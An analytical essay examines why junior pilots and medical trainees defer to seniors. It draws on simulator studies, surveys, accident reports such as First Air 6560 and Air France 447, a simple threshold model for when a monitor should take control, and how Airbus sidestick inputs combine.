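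In *Hierarchy in the Cockpit*, Fabre (2022) tested 17 male student pilots who had nearly finished their training. *Hierarchical Pressure In The Cockpit* (2020), an earlier conference abstract by Fabre, Matton and colleagues, describes the procedure. The students first looked at 50 pictures of a cockpit's main flight display, covering four levels of risk, and decided alone whether to land. The experimenter then praised a visiting Air France captain as a great pilot with long experience. The captain, a real A380 pilot, came in wearing his uniform, shook hands firmly, told an invented story about landing in difficult conditions, and left the room.

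The students judged the pictures again, this time as first officer to a captain whose script was to land in all but the extremely risky situations. For each picture, they first made a choice that the captain would not see. They then learned his choice and made a final decision, which they knew he would be told.

Fabre reports in The Conversation that the students' likelihood of landing rose by 19% in moderately risky situations and by 15% in highly risky ones. The article does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases, and the difference is large.

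| Risk | Landed when alone | Captain's choice | With the captain, if percentage points | With the captain, if relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 57% | Land | 76% | 68% |
| High | 34% | Land | 49% | 39% |

The increases of 19% and 15% are probably in percentage points. According to the conference abstract, the students chose to land 15% more often overall when the captain was involved, mostly because of the moderately and highly risky situations. If landings in those situations had risen by only 19% and 15% in relative terms, the overall increase should have been clearly below 15%, because the other situations contributed little to it. This inference is not conclusive because it relies on preliminary results.

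When the captain chose to go around in extremely risky situations, the students still decided to land in 8% of those situations. According to Fabre, most of the students insisted on landing at least once, which she attributes to overconfidence in pilots with almost no real flying experience. When deciding alone, they had chosen to land in 30% of these situations, so deferring to a captain who was right seems to have prevented many bad decisions. If the other figures are percentage points, this 22-point fall is larger than either increase.

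The timing of the changes offers some evidence about motives. In moderately risky situations, the students were more willing to land than they had been alone, even before they learned the captain's choice. Fabre suggests that they wanted to look competent, but the captain was not going to see these first choices, so it is unclear whom they were trying to impress. The captain's story may have persuaded them that such landings were feasible, or seeing the pictures a second time may have made them bolder. Every student made the solo decisions first, and no comparison group repeated the task without a captain.

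In highly risky situations, the students changed their decisions only after learning that the captain wanted to land. This is better evidence of deference, because they had just made a more cautious choice in private. Students who saw the captain as more authoritarian shifted further towards his decision, but how trustworthy they rated him made no detectable difference (a correlation of 0.11). They also took longer to oppose him than to agree. Fabre's article suggests that they were afraid to oppose him. That is plausible, but with 17 people the 95% confidence interval for the trust correlation runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.6, so some students may have changed their minds because they trusted his judgement.

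The status gap was also about as wide as it gets in aviation, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary crews. And the student was in effect the pilot flying, so he had to stand by his own decision against a senior colleague's advice, whereas a monitoring first officer has to interrupt what a senior colleague is already doing.

### Harmful decisions in medical simulations

Medical simulations come closer to that situation, because the senior person is making the mistake and the junior has to object. Garber, Posner and colleagues (2022), in *Facing hierarchy*, studied eight doctors training in obstetrics in Ottawa. Each saw an abnormal fetal heart tracing that called for an urgent caesarean section. A more senior trainee played the supervising physician and followed a script that had them refuse to act.

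In interviews afterwards, the eight trainees gave several reasons why objecting was hard. One wondered whether she was wrong, since she was still learning. Another worried about future jobs. Others mentioned the supervisor's position or did not want the patient to lose confidence in the team. Some trainees gave more than one of these reasons.

The trainees also differed in what they wanted to achieve by speaking. Some reported the heart tracing and felt they had done their duty, because the decision was the supervisor's. Others chose their facts to steer the supervisor towards a caesarean without openly disagreeing, and one of them avoided phrases such as "this baby might die". A few were ready to confront the supervisor, bring in another doctor or start moving the patient to the operating room. When persuasion failed, some told themselves that the delay would probably make no difference.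 An observer might count them all as having spoken up, but only some were asking for a different decision.

The trainees knew the "supervisor", a fellow trainee with no real power over their careers, but they still said that the hierarchy felt real. Real punishment therefore does not seem necessary to produce the effect, although the trainees may have been playing their parts as they thought a trainee should.

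In an earlier experiment with 49 participants, Sydor and colleagues (2013) tested whether a less hierarchical operating room would help trainees challenge a senior anaesthetist's wrong decision during a simulated emergency. According to Garber and colleagues, trainees struggled to argue for the right course under both steep and flat hierarchies. In follow-up interviews, they described avoiding conflict and treating the decision as someone else's responsibility. Trainees may bring their expectations about rank with them, so that one friendly senior makes little difference. Some may also have been unsure which decision was medically right, which would keep them quiet under any hierarchy.

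Taylor, Columbus and colleagues (2024), in *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, ran a larger study at another Canadian hospital, with 39 participants in 13 simulations. In each simulation, an obstetrician secretly followed a script with five lapses, such as responding late to a call for help or asking for a drug that could harm the patient. This gave the 26 other participants 65 scripted chances to object. They rarely challenged the obstetrician directly, and instead either accepted the error or responded with a question, a fact or a gesture.

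The obstetricians knew they were making mistakes and expected plain objections, but they came to see many of the team members' remarks as challenges only in the discussion afterwards. A leader who believes he is right would presumably miss even more of them. However, some team members may have described a vague remark as a challenge only after learning that the error was deliberate.

### What people report and what they do

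Simulations supply much less of the evidence than surveys do. Krenz and Burtscher (2020), in *Investigating voice in action teams*, reviewed 26 quantitative studies of speaking up among professionals in medicine, aviation and the military. In half of them researchers observed behavior, and in the other half they asked people about it. The surveys were much bigger, though. Adding up the sample sizes in the review gives about 9,200 participants in the surveys and 1,300 in the observational studies, so nearly nine in ten people described their behavior or attitudes instead of showing them. (Two of the survey papers may share a sample of 837, but this barely changes the proportion.)

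All 13 observational studies took place in healthcare, and 12 were simulations. Both aviation studies were surveys. One described a problem during boarding to 1,490 participants and asked them to rate their willingness to tell the captain, from 0 (silence) to 100 (definitely speaking up). The review included only studies that measured speaking up as a separate variable and excluded student samples, so it omits some relevant work, including Berman's observations of ordinary flights. Even so, most of what researchers know about pilots' motives comes from asking pilots.

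Self-reports are useful for learning about fear or doubt, which an observer cannot see, but they are much less reliable as a measure of how often people speak up. Krenz and Burtscher warn that people's accounts of how they would behave differ most from what they actually do when a situation is threatening or embarrassing, as challenging a superior usually is. The obstetricians in the simulations misjudged other people in a similar way, expecting direct objections but getting hints.

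The questions also varied widely. Some were about past behavior and others about attitudes, willingness or the atmosphere at work. Some did not specify who would be listening. A nurse who readily corrects another nurse but never a surgeon could score well on a questionnaire that leaves this out, which would hide the effect of the authority gradient.

### When a hint may be good enough

Taylor and colleagues argue that hinting can be a reasonable choice in obstetrics, although safety training usually treats it as a failure. The patient is awake, often with her partner beside her, and hears everything. Participants worried that open disagreement would frighten her and damage her trust in the staff. A nurse can instead remark that the baby's heart rate has been at 60 for three minutes, or get the equipment ready for a caesarean. One doctor described the heart-rate remark as a nudge that helps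 when stress has narrowed her attention. Taylor and colleagues also cite other research suggesting that leaders respond well to facts stated without judgement.

First officers' habit of hinting may reflect a fairly accurate idea of what captains like to hear. Fischer and Orasanu asked 31 captains to rate the different wordings as though a first officer had said them. The captains considered hints more effective than commands. They also gave high ratings to statements about what the crew needed to do, which are polite but specify the action. For both ranks, adding a reason made a request seem more effective but no less direct.

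But the researchers had defined an effective remark as one that suited the problem "while maintaining a positive crew climate", so a command from a first officer was bound to lose points even if it would have turned the aircraft faster. The obstetricians' preferences have a similar weakness, because they had often failed to recognise the style of warning they preferred. Taylor and colleagues do not claim that hints work better. Their participants gave examples of hints that failed, and said that a tired or distracted leader could easily miss one.

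It is also worrying that the participants often justified silence by citing the patient's confidence and seldom discussed her safety. Taylor and colleagues suggest that immediate, certain embarrassment can outweigh a later harm that may never happen. Pilots cannot cite passengers' confidence in the same way, because passengers don't hear them.

Hinting first is sensible when the leader is attentive and there is time to be plainer if the hint fails. On flight 8509, the crew had no time to become more direct gradually.

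### National culture

The best-known explanation for silence in the cockpit is national culture. Malcolm Gladwell popularised it in *Outliers* (2008), which argued that Korean habits of deference contributed to Korean Air's poor safety record in the 1990s. The argument draws on Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede's power distance index, which is meant to measure how far the less powerful members of a society accept and expect unequal power. Becker gives scores of 11 for Austria, 35 for Britain and Germany, 40 for the United States, 69 for Brazil and 104 for Malaysia.

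Hofstede calculated the index from three survey results: how many people prefer a consultative boss, how many say they have an autocratic one, and how often subordinates are afraid to disagree. The third closely resembles the behavior the index is supposed to explain, so attributing first officers' silence to their country's high score is partly circular. A national average is also weak evidence about any particular pilot.

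In a study published in 2000, Ashleigh Merritt applied Hofstede's power distance index to pilots from 19 countries. The pilots' scores still differed by country despite their shared profession. But pilots generally scored higher than Hofstede's original respondents and were more afraid to disagree with superiors. Merritt attributed this to the hierarchy of the cockpit. If that is right, working as a pilot raises power distance even in low-scoring countries.

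Becker looked for an effect of culture in his accident and incident data. If deference prevents first officers from correcting captains, the captain should have been flying in a larger share of events at airlines from high-scoring countries. Reports often omitted the pilots' nationalities, so he used the score of the airline's home country. Across 785 events, the correlation was 0.15 in the expected direction, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. When he added the pilots' ages and flying hours in a logistic regression, the association was no longer statistically significant. He concluded that there was no evidence for an effect of culture.

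However, missing data had reduced the regression to 144 events. The original correlation is equivalent to a logistic coefficient of roughly 0.016 per point on the index, and the regression gave 0.014, with a standard error of 0.015. The estimated effect had therefore hardly changed, and most of the loss of significance came from the smaller sample. If the regression's estimate is correct, a difference of 40 points would make the odds that the captain was flying about 1.75 times as high. The 95% confidence interval for this odds ratio runs from about 0.5 to 5.7, so the regression is compatible with a large effect of culture, no effect, or an effect in the opposite direction.

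Which pilot was flying is also only an indirect measure of who spoke up. If rules that reserve difficult landings for captains are more common where power distance is high, they could produce the correlation even if first officers everywhere were equally outspoken. Becker's finding on age has a similar problem. First officers averaged 34 years old in events where the captain was flying and 39 in events where they were flying themselves. Younger first officers may be more deferential, but captains may also let them fly less.

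Fischer and Orasanu presented their scenarios to 376 pilots from three European countries, asked what they would say, and compared the answers with those of American pilots. Earlier attitude surveys had found a steeper hierarchy among European crews than among American ones, so the researchers expected a wider gap between captains and first officers in Europe. They found the reverse, with European captains hinting more than American captains and European first officers giving more commands than American first officers. The European groups also differed from one another. In high-risk incidents, first officers in one group switched mainly to commands, while those in another barely changed their wording. No Asian, African or Latin American airline took part, so the study does not test Gladwell's claim about Korea. It suggests that attitude surveys, on which much of the cultural argument depends,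 are a poor guide to how pilots would word a challenge.

### US-Bangla flight 211

A crash at Kathmandu on 12 March 2018 shows how hard it is to identify culture as the cause in a single case. US-Bangla flight 211, a Dash 8 turboprop from Dhaka, missed its approach, made confused turns near the airport and crashed beside the runway, killing 51 of the 71 people on board. Bangladesh scores high for power distance, but the two pilots also differed greatly in experience. The captain, who was flying, had about 5,500 flying hours and the first officer had 390. Nepal's accident investigation commission attributed the crash to disorientation and a complete loss of situational awareness, and listed a very steep gradient between the pilots among the contributing factors.

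The captain was also in visible distress. A colleague had questioned his reputation as an instructor, and he talked about it at length during the flight. He had slept badly and smoked in the cockpit. The commission named his stress as another contributing factor. A junior pilot from any country might have found it hard to correct a senior instructor in that state. She might have feared upsetting him further, or been too distracted by him to follow the approach.

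She may also have been as lost as he was, and so had no clear warning to hold back. The gap in experience alone could account for that. Culture may have made speaking up harder for her, but we can't separate its influence from that of inexperience or the captain's behavior from this crash alone. Recordings of her flights with calmer captains, or of his with more experienced first officers, would have been better evidence.

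## Why do monitors who object still not take control?

Researchers can test whether first officers are able and willing to take control when the captain offers no opposition. *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?* describes a simulator study from the 1970s in which captains pretended to lose consciousness during a landing and nearly one in four first officers failed to take over. The figure appears to come from work at United Airlines by the doctors Harper, Kidera and Cullen. Besco (1990), in *Subtle Incapacitation Of Pilots*, credits them and Harry Orlady, a United captain, as pioneers in this field.

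A later and much larger series had a far better result. *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter of the International Civil Aviation Organization's medical manual, describes a 1984 study by Chapman, the medical director of a major British airline. The study covered more than 1,300 simulated incapacitations at critical phases of flight, all during routine competency checks. In 500 of them, the crew also had to deal with another major failure. Of the 800 in which the incapacitation was the only problem, one in 400 ended in a simulator crash, and the second pilot took control successfully in the rest.

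The two rates differ about a hundredfold, but they measure different outcomes. The older rate is for first officers who did not take over, while Chapman's is for crashes. A first officer who hesitated for a long time before saving the aircraft might count as a failure in the first study and a success in the second. Chapman's pilots also expected something to go wrong, because they were taking a check. Many had probably practised for this emergency, since the International Civil Aviation Organization began requiring incapacitation training in the 1970s.

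The chapter does not give the share of cases in which the incapacitated pilot was the captain. Some of the successes may therefore have been captains taking over from first officers, which is easier. But a rate of one in 400 means only two crashes in the 800 cases. Even if the captain was incapacitated in half the cases, including both crashes, first officers would have failed in about one case in 200.

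Aviation doctors rely on these takeovers when they decide who is fit to fly. Under the "1% rule", medical incapacitation should cause a fatal accident no more than once in a billion flying hours. The rule assumes that a tenth of each flight is critical and that one in 100 incapacitations in that tenth ends fatally. The manual uses one in 100 instead of one in 400 because Chapman's pilots could anticipate the test. On these assumptions, a second pilot cuts the risk by a factor of 1,000, so the rule allows each pilot a chance of incapacitation of up to one in a million per hour, or about 1% a year. If one in four critical incapacitations ended fatally, the second pilot would cut the risk by a factor of only 40, and the allowed chance would fall to about 0.04% a year.

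When a captain collapses, the first officer has no one to argue with, and nobody will later dispute that he had to act. In this case, *r* in the earlier formula is zero and *t*, the chance of a takeover, is close to one. Chapman's results show that second pilots with some training can take over quickly enough when the need is obvious. According to the chapter, however, training seems less effective when the incapacitation is mental.

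### The two-communication rule

An incapacitated pilot may sit upright with open eyes while the autopilot flies, so a missing answer can be the first sign of trouble. An older series of 81 simulated incapacitations showed that pilots needed a way to detect such cases early, which led to the two-communication rule. Under the version in *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a pilot should suspect a subtle incapacitation when a colleague does not respond appropriately to two spoken communications, or to one about a significant deviation from procedure or the normal flight path. This version requires only suspicion, but some airlines also authorise the monitor to take control.

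The rule works well when the captain says nothing, because the monitor hardly needs to judge anything. He speaks twice, hears no reply and takes control. If the captain replies, the monitor has to decide whether the reply was appropriate, and that usually means deciding who is right about the flight. "It's correcting" is a normal answer and is inappropriate only if the aircraft is not correcting, which may be what the two pilots disagree about.

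The chapter calls the hard case "cognitive incapacitation", in which a pilot is disoriented or obstinate but "physically able and vocally responsive", and describes it as most difficult when that pilot is the captain. Most of its discussion concerns patterns of behavior over several flights. One captain twice descended 400 to 500 feet below his assigned altitude despite his colleague's calls, and missed several radio messages. A first officer can report such a captain to management afterwards, but reporting does not help during the descent.

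A second warning may add little to the first, as an accident at Newark on 3 May 2026 shows. A United Airlines Boeing 767 struck a light pole on the New Jersey Turnpike just before landing, and a truck driver suffered minor injuries. According to the preliminary report, as described in NPR's *NTSB says United jet was too slow and too low in Newark landing accident* (2026), the first officer recalled telling the captain that he was slow, and moments later that he was still slow and a little low. The captain said that he had heard a call about airspeed but felt that the aircraft was in a safe position to land. The captain was conscious and had reached a different judgement, so a rule designed to detect incapacitation fits the case badly. There may also have been too little time for a safe takeover.

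Besco noted in 1990 that a captain who wants the controls says "I've got it" and everyone understands, but first officers had no universally accepted equivalent. He wanted one as clear as a fighter pilot's order to break right, which the leader obeys without discussion. He also quoted a paragraph that had been in American Airlines' procedures for more than 25 years. It made the first officer responsible for always telling the captain about mishandling or danger, however often the captain ignored him, and it gave the captain the privilege of disregarding the advice. This protected first officers who spoke up, so it should have raised *v*, the chance of a spoken warning, but it also implied that their duty ended with advice.

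### First Air flight 6560

On 20 August 2011, a First Air Boeing 737 approached Resolute Bay in the Canadian Arctic in cloud, with the captain flying. The aircraft drifted to the right of its course and hit a hill about a nautical mile east of the runway, killing 12 of the 15 people on board. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A11H0002* explains how the two pilots came to disagree about where they were.

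The aircraft should have followed the localizer, a radio beam that marks the line of the runway. The captain had probably moved the control wheel hard enough to switch the autopilot out of the mode that follows the beam, and neither pilot noticed. A compass error of about 17 degrees then made the aircraft appear to be heading back towards the beam when it was moving away. The captain trusted the apparent heading, while the first officer gave more weight to the localizer needle and the GPS, which both showed the aircraft to the right of its course.

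| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 159 to 142 | The first officer makes five remarks about the aircraft being off course |
| 139 to 135 | The captain twice indicates that the autopilot is tracking properly |
| 105 | The first officer asks him to confirm that the localizer needle is at its limit |
| 95 | The first officer disputes that they are on the beam and mentions the hill |
| 82 | The first officer suggests abandoning the approach and then solving the problem |
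| 79 | The captain says that he will continue, and the first officer acknowledges this |
| 70 | The first officer says that they are three miles out and not configured for landing |
| 63 | The first officer says that they need to go left; the captain replies that he can't |
| 44 | The first officer begins another suggestion, and the captain interrupts with a flap instruction |
| 5 | The first officer uses the captain's first name and says, "I don't like this" |
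| 4 | An automatic alarm warns of the rate of descent |
| 2 | The first officer says, "Go around" |
| 1 | The captain calls for go-around thrust |

The first officer noticed the error and voiced it repeatedly, so this accident is much better evidence about takeovers than flight 8509. His warnings were often indirect. The board thinks that he meant the remark about configuration as a reason to go around, but that the captain took it as a reminder to lower the flaps. But the captain understood the earlier suggestion to abandon the approach and rejected it within three seconds.

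First Air had a two-communication rule that authorised a first officer to take control from an obviously or subtly incapacitated pilot. This captain was answering questions and moving the controls, but the Transportation Safety Board of Canada concluded from his persistence that stress and workload had subtly incapacitated him. The first officer probably either did not recognise this or decided that the rule did not apply.

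If persisting in an error under stress counts as incapacitation, the rule becomes "take over when the captain is wrong and won't listen". That may be a good rule, but a first officer can apply it only if he is already confident that the captain is wrong, and can no longer rely on counting unanswered calls. The board criticised the rule for depending on the monitor's judgement, and pointed out that First Air had no guidance on what to do when a captain responds but does not change an unsafe course.

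The board also asked other First Air 737 pilots what they would have done. All of them said that a localizer needle at its limit required a go-around, but that a first officer could not command one, and they could not see a first officer taking control from a captain. When the investigators asked how a monitor should deal with an unstable approach below 1,000 feet, one pilot did say that he would take control as a last resort. Some pilots needed up to 90 seconds to answer, whereas the first officer of flight 6560 had 70 seconds between his remark about configuration and the impact.

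Rank probably explains part of his restraint, since the board concluded that he "likely felt inhibited", but he was also overloaded. He missed five required calls while setting the aircraft up for landing, and the board thought that the workload left him less capacity to plan how to change the captain's mind. He may also have doubted himself, because at one point he asked the captain whether they had done something wrong.

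He had 4,848 flying hours and had been a captain on another type of aircraft at the same airline. But only 103 of his hours were on the 737, compared with the captain's 5,200, so some deference on questions about the 737's autopilot would have been reasonable. The accident therefore does not show how much of his restraint came from the captain's rank and how much from the captain's greater knowledge of the aircraft.

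### Permission to take over

Three months after the flight 6560 accident, First Air issued a memorandum on moving from an advisory role to taking control, and allowed any crew member to command a go-around. The board had described the PACE scheme, in which a first officer probes with a question, alerts the captain to a specific concern, challenges him with the likely consequence, and finally takes control. The first officer on flight 6560 proposed an alternative but went no further. According to the board, adopting PACE gives the first officer both the responsibility and the authority to take control.

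Permission to take control may not be enough, however. The board cites three other cases in which the first officer did not take control even though the company had some form of two-communication rule.

| Case | Warnings or errors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737, Yogyakarta, 2007 | The captain repeatedly ignored warnings to go around | Runway overrun; 21 killed |
| Boeing 737, Mangalore, 2010 | The first officer advised a go-around three times | Runway overrun; 158 killed |
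| Sikorsky S-92 helicopter, offshore, 2011 | The captain, possibly disoriented, did not recover from an unusual attitude | Descent stopped 38 feet above the water |

The Mangalore investigators partly blamed ambiguous instructions about when a first officer could start a go-around. This explains the other two cases less well, because in both the first officer went against company instructions by not acting. In the helicopter case, a rule about unanswered challenges closely fitted the situation but still failed.

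The board selected these cases because the first officers did not act, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often such rules succeed. They do show that first officers sometimes do not take control even when their company has told them to.

### Ordering a go-around

A monitor can stop a landing without touching the controls by calling for a go-around. In *How role assignment impacts decision-making in high-risk environments*, Behrend and Dehais (2020) tested 62 pilots from one airline in a full-flight simulator, half as pilot flying and half as pilot monitoring. Each participant flew an approach to Munich with a pilot of the opposite rank, whom the researchers had told to behave neutrally.

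At 700 feet, the cockpit display began to show a tailwind above the aircraft's 10-knot limit, but air traffic control still reported a wind within it. Pilots see such conflicts fairly often, because controllers give a two-minute average measured on the ground, while the aircraft calculates the wind at its own height. The company's procedures allowed the pilots to land or go around.

Captains chose to go around more often than first officers. The paper shows each group's results only in a graph, but just one set of counts fits the totals and test statistics in the text.

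| Participant's role | Captains who went around | First officers who went around |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot flying | 10 of 16 (63%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Pilot monitoring | 11 of 16 (69%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |

The difference between captains and first officers was statistically significant among the monitors (p = 0.011) but not among the pilots flying (p = 0.10). The counts do not show that rank holds first officers back only when they are monitoring, because a test of whether the gap differs between the two roles gives a p-value of about 0.4. First officers also went around only about half as often as captains when they were flying and did not have to overrule anyone, so some of the gap among monitors may reflect confidence or a different view of the wind. Landing was also a defensible choice, so the first officers who continued had not necessarily failed to correct an error.

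Eye-tracking data make it less likely that the monitoring first officers missed the wind display, although a pilot can look at a number without taking it in. Below 200 feet, monitors directed about 23% of their fixations at the display, compared with 6% for pilots flying. Behrend and Dehais attribute this difference to the pilots' role rather than their rank.

Monitors of both ranks decided later than pilots flying, on average 9.2 seconds after passing 200 feet, compared with 6.4 seconds for pilots flying. Most monitors read out the wind before they called for a go-around, perhaps hoping that the pilot flying would make the decision. At a typical rate of descent, the aircraft drops about 30 feet in the extra 2.8 seconds.

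Taking control is a bigger step than ordering a go-around, and captains took control more often than first officers in both the accident data and Palmer and colleagues' simulator study. But Becker found a general reluctance to intervene in his surveys of pilots, so rank may not be the only obstacle. He asked pilots about interventions in practice and had them choose their first four steps in a set of scenarios. He concluded that differences in status still hinder intervention. Pilots who saw themselves more as safety managers than as aircraft operators were more cautious and rated the status of the second in command more highly. A survey cannot show whether that self-image makes pilots more ready to take over.

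### How sure should a monitor be?

A simple model can show how doubt and fear of punishment might combine. Suppose the monitor thinks that there is a probability *p* of disaster if nobody acts. A disaster causes harm *H*, and a needless takeover costs *C*. Assume for now that a takeover always prevents the disaster and costs nothing when it is needed. Waiting then has an expected cost of *pH*, while taking over has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. The monitor should take over when

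p > C / (C + H)

If he also expects a personal penalty *S* for a needless takeover, the threshold rises to

p > (C + S) / (C + S + H)

The values in the table are invented, with *H* = 100 and *C* = 5 throughout.

| Invented case | Probability of disaster needed to justify a takeover |
|---|---|
| No personal penalty | 5% |
| Penalty of 1 for a needless takeover | 6% |
| Penalty of 45 for a needless takeover | 33% |
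| Penalty of 45 for any takeover, needed or not | 48% |
| Penalty of 45 for a needless takeover, and takeovers work only half the time | 50% |

With a penalty of 45, a monitor who sees a 20% chance of disaster would wait, even though everyone on board would be better off if he took over. The penalty may also apply when a takeover was necessary, because preventing the disaster removes the best evidence that it was coming. The captain can then claim that he was about to correct the problem himself.

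The penalty could even be physical. In January 2026, EVA Air suspended a pilot who had allegedly punched his first officer while their aircraft was taxiing at Los Angeles. Huang and Mazzetta (2026), in *EVA Air pilot probed for assaulting first officer while taxiing at LAX*, trace the allegation to a whistleblower's account on a Taiwanese website. According to that account, the first officer warned several times that the aircraft was exceeding the 30-knot taxi limit, then applied the brakes himself, and the other pilot hit him at least four times, leaving one hand swollen and bruised.

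EVA Air said its flight data showed no speeding, and both the airline and Taiwan's aviation regulator opened investigations. If the allegation and the data are both correct, the first officer suffered for a needless intervention, which is the situation *S* represents. The first officer did act, so the case does not show that fear stops people from intervening, but it could discourage other first officers who hear about it.

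### When the monitor's own life is at stake

In the air, *H* usually includes the monitor's own death, so a penalty of 45 would have to be almost half as bad as dying along with everyone else on board. Few pilots would consider a reprimand, or even the loss of a career, that bad. A penalty of 1 seems more realistic, and it raises the threshold only from about 5% to 6%. Punishment may matter more in taxiing disputes and simulator checks, where nobody expects to die. But if a first officer believes that a crash is likely, a rational fear of punishment should not stop him from taking control.

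A first officer who objects to an unstable approach may not believe it will end in an accident. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada cites estimates that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue 97% of those to a landing. It also reports 24.4 million departures by large Western-built jets in 2012, so crews probably continued between about 830,000 and 950,000 unstable approaches that year. Even if 100 of them had ended in serious accidents, the risk would have been only about one in 9,000. A first officer who has watched many bad approaches end in ordinary landings has reason to expect the next one to end the same way.

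That still wouldn't justify letting an unstable approach continue. The invented values make a needless intervention one-twentieth as bad as a disaster, but a needless go-around usually uses only some fuel and a few minutes. This is so minor compared with a fatal crash that going around is justified when the odds of a crash are one in 9,000.

A forced takeover near the ground is dangerous because the pilots may struggle over the controls. If one such takeover in 1,000 caused a crash, taking over would be justified only if the monitor believed that continuing was at least as risky. It therefore makes sense for first officers to call for a go-around early but be slower to seize the controls. This leaves them with a difficult decision when the captain hears the call and refuses.

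Uncertainty probably explains much of the delay on flight 6560. The first officer knew they should go around, but he may not have known how close they were to the hill. The localizer needle reaches its limit at a fairly small deviation and stays there, so it looked the same when the aircraft was about 2,800 feet to the right of the beam as it did later at 4,400 feet. Eleven seconds before impact, he said they were just over the shoreline, probably because he had mistaken a pond for the sea.

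The model also assumes that the monitor considers taking over. The First Air pilots who needed up to 90 seconds to answer the investigators were under no time pressure and had nothing else to do. An overloaded first officer may keep looking for a better way to persuade the captain without ever thinking of taking control. Fear of the captain's anger may also matter more than the model assumes, as embarrassment may have in the obstetric simulations.

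Waiting for certainty has its own cost, because takeovers become less likely to work as the aircraft gets lower. If the chance of success is *e*, the threshold becomes

p > (C + S) / (C + S + eH)

With the realistic penalty of 1, a monitor needs to estimate the chance of disaster at 6% before taking over if the takeover is sure to work, but at 38% if it has only a one-in-ten chance of working. The monitor's estimate of the danger may rise over time, but so does the threshold as a takeover becomes less likely to succeed. On flight 6560, the captain himself began a go-around less than a second before impact, too late for anyone to save the aircraft.

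## What goes wrong when it is unclear who has control?

A monitor who decides to take over still has to make sure that the other pilot lets go of the controls. Pilots do this with a fixed exchange of words called a positive transfer of control. In a takeover, the monitor says "I have control" and the pilot flying answers "you have control". In a handover, the pilot flying says "you have control" and the monitor answers "I have control". American instructors teach a third call, in which the pilot who gave up the controls repeats that the other pilot now has them.

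A pilot who says "I have control" accepts the job of flying, including any correction the aircraft needs at that moment. Saying "you have control" confirms that the pilot has let go and is now monitoring. Nobody may be flying if one pilot offers control and the other doesn't accept it, and both may be flying if one claims control and the other doesn't release it. One person may also have control while the rest of the crew, or even that person, believes that somebody else has it.

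A captain who notices a first officer's hands on the controls cannot tell from that alone whether the first officer is taking over, helping or just getting ready. OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for flight crews, describes a business jet that descended below its cleared altitude while approaching Hong Kong in 2016. The first officer, who found his captain aggressive, later said, "I had my hands on the controls, but I couldn't take over".

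OPSGROUP also warns that the pilot who takes control works alone for a while. The other pilot is now supposed to be monitoring, but he may be confused or offended, and it takes time to bring him back into the work.

### Linked columns and separate sidesticks

On Boeing airliners, and on most older types, a linkage connects the two pilots' control columns. When one pilot pulls, the other column moves too, so the monitor can see the input, or feel it if his hands are on the column. If the pilots push in opposite directions, each feels the other's force. (Many types have a mechanism that separates the two sides under a heavy enough load, in case one side jams.)

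Airbus airliners since the A320 have a small sidestick on the outer side of each pilot's seat. The two sticks are not linked, so the monitoring pilot's stick stays still when the flying pilot moves the other one. The flying pilot's hand is also on the far side of the cockpit, so the monitoring pilot mostly has to work out what the flying pilot is doing from the instruments.

If both pilots move their sticks, the flight computers add the two signals together, up to the maximum that one stick could produce alone. On a scale from −1 (fully nose-down) to +1 (fully nose-up),

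command = left stick + right stick, limited to between −1 and +1

| Left stick | Right stick | Command to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +1 |
| −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 |
| +0.6 | +0.6 | +1 |

Suppose the pilot on the right is wrongly holding his stick fully back. A monitoring pilot who pushes the other stick halfway forward without taking control only halves the error, and a full push only cancels it. When both pilots correct in the same direction, they can overcorrect, as in the last row.

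When both sticks are in use, a recorded voice says "dual input" and lights flash in front of the pilots. A pilot can stop the dual input by holding down the priority button on his stick, which disables the other stick. The voice then announces "priority left" or "priority right", and a red arrow lights up in front of the pilot who has lost control. If both pilots press their buttons, the one who pressed last gets priority. If a pilot holds the button down for about 40 seconds, the other stick stays off after he releases it, but pressing either button restores it.

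The button lets a pilot take control from a colleague who has collapsed onto his stick, but it also lets a conscious colleague take control straight back. It determines which stick works, but the pilots still have to agree on who is flying. Dual inputs are not rare in accidents, since Becker and Ayton found as many of them as announced changes of control.

### Air France flight 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012. The flight carried a captain and two co-pilots so that each could rest. Before the captain left the cockpit for his break shortly after 2:00, he implied that the co-pilot in the right seat, who was flying, would act as relief captain. The other co-pilot was not yet awake, and the captain never confirmed the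 arrangement in front of both.

The right-seat pilot was 32 and had spent 807 hours flying that type of aircraft. The left-seat pilot was 37, had spent 4,479 hours flying it and also held a management job at the airline's operations centre. Less than ten minutes after the captain left the cockpit, the aircraft lost reliable speed readings.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects; the right-seat pilot says "I have the controls" and his colleague acknowledges |
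| 2:10:16 | The left-seat pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| Soon after 2:10:25 | The left-seat pilot says that they are climbing and asks his colleague several times to descend |
| 2:10:50 | The left-seat pilot starts calling the captain |
| 2:10:51 | A continuous stall warning begins; the right-seat pilot makes nose-up inputs |
| 2:11:37 | The left-seat pilot says "controls to the left" and takes priority; the right-seat pilot takes it back almost immediately, without a word |
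| 2:11:42 | The captain returns |
| About 2:13:47 | Both pilots move their sticks, and the right-seat pilot says "go ahead you have the controls" |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea |

Confusion about who had control did not cause Air France 447 to stall, though it could have made a recovery harder. For the first 92 seconds of the emergency, the right-seat pilot had claimed control and his colleague had accepted it. The aircraft had already stalled by the time the left-seat pilot took priority. A commentator in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Verdict on Air France 447* therefore overstates the confusion in writing that the co-pilots never seemed to have a clear understanding of who was flying.

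During those 92 seconds, the left-seat pilot's main difficulty was seeing what his colleague was doing. The BEA points out that one pilot cannot easily observe the other's sidestick inputs, and that darkness and cloud made the aircraft's attitude harder to monitor. He noticed the climb and asked for a descent, but his colleague lowered the nose too little to stop it. The BEA thinks the left-seat pilot probably took this as a sign that his colleague was correcting the flight path, and went back to diagnosing the fault. With linked columns, he would have been more likely to notice the nose-up inputs that followed.

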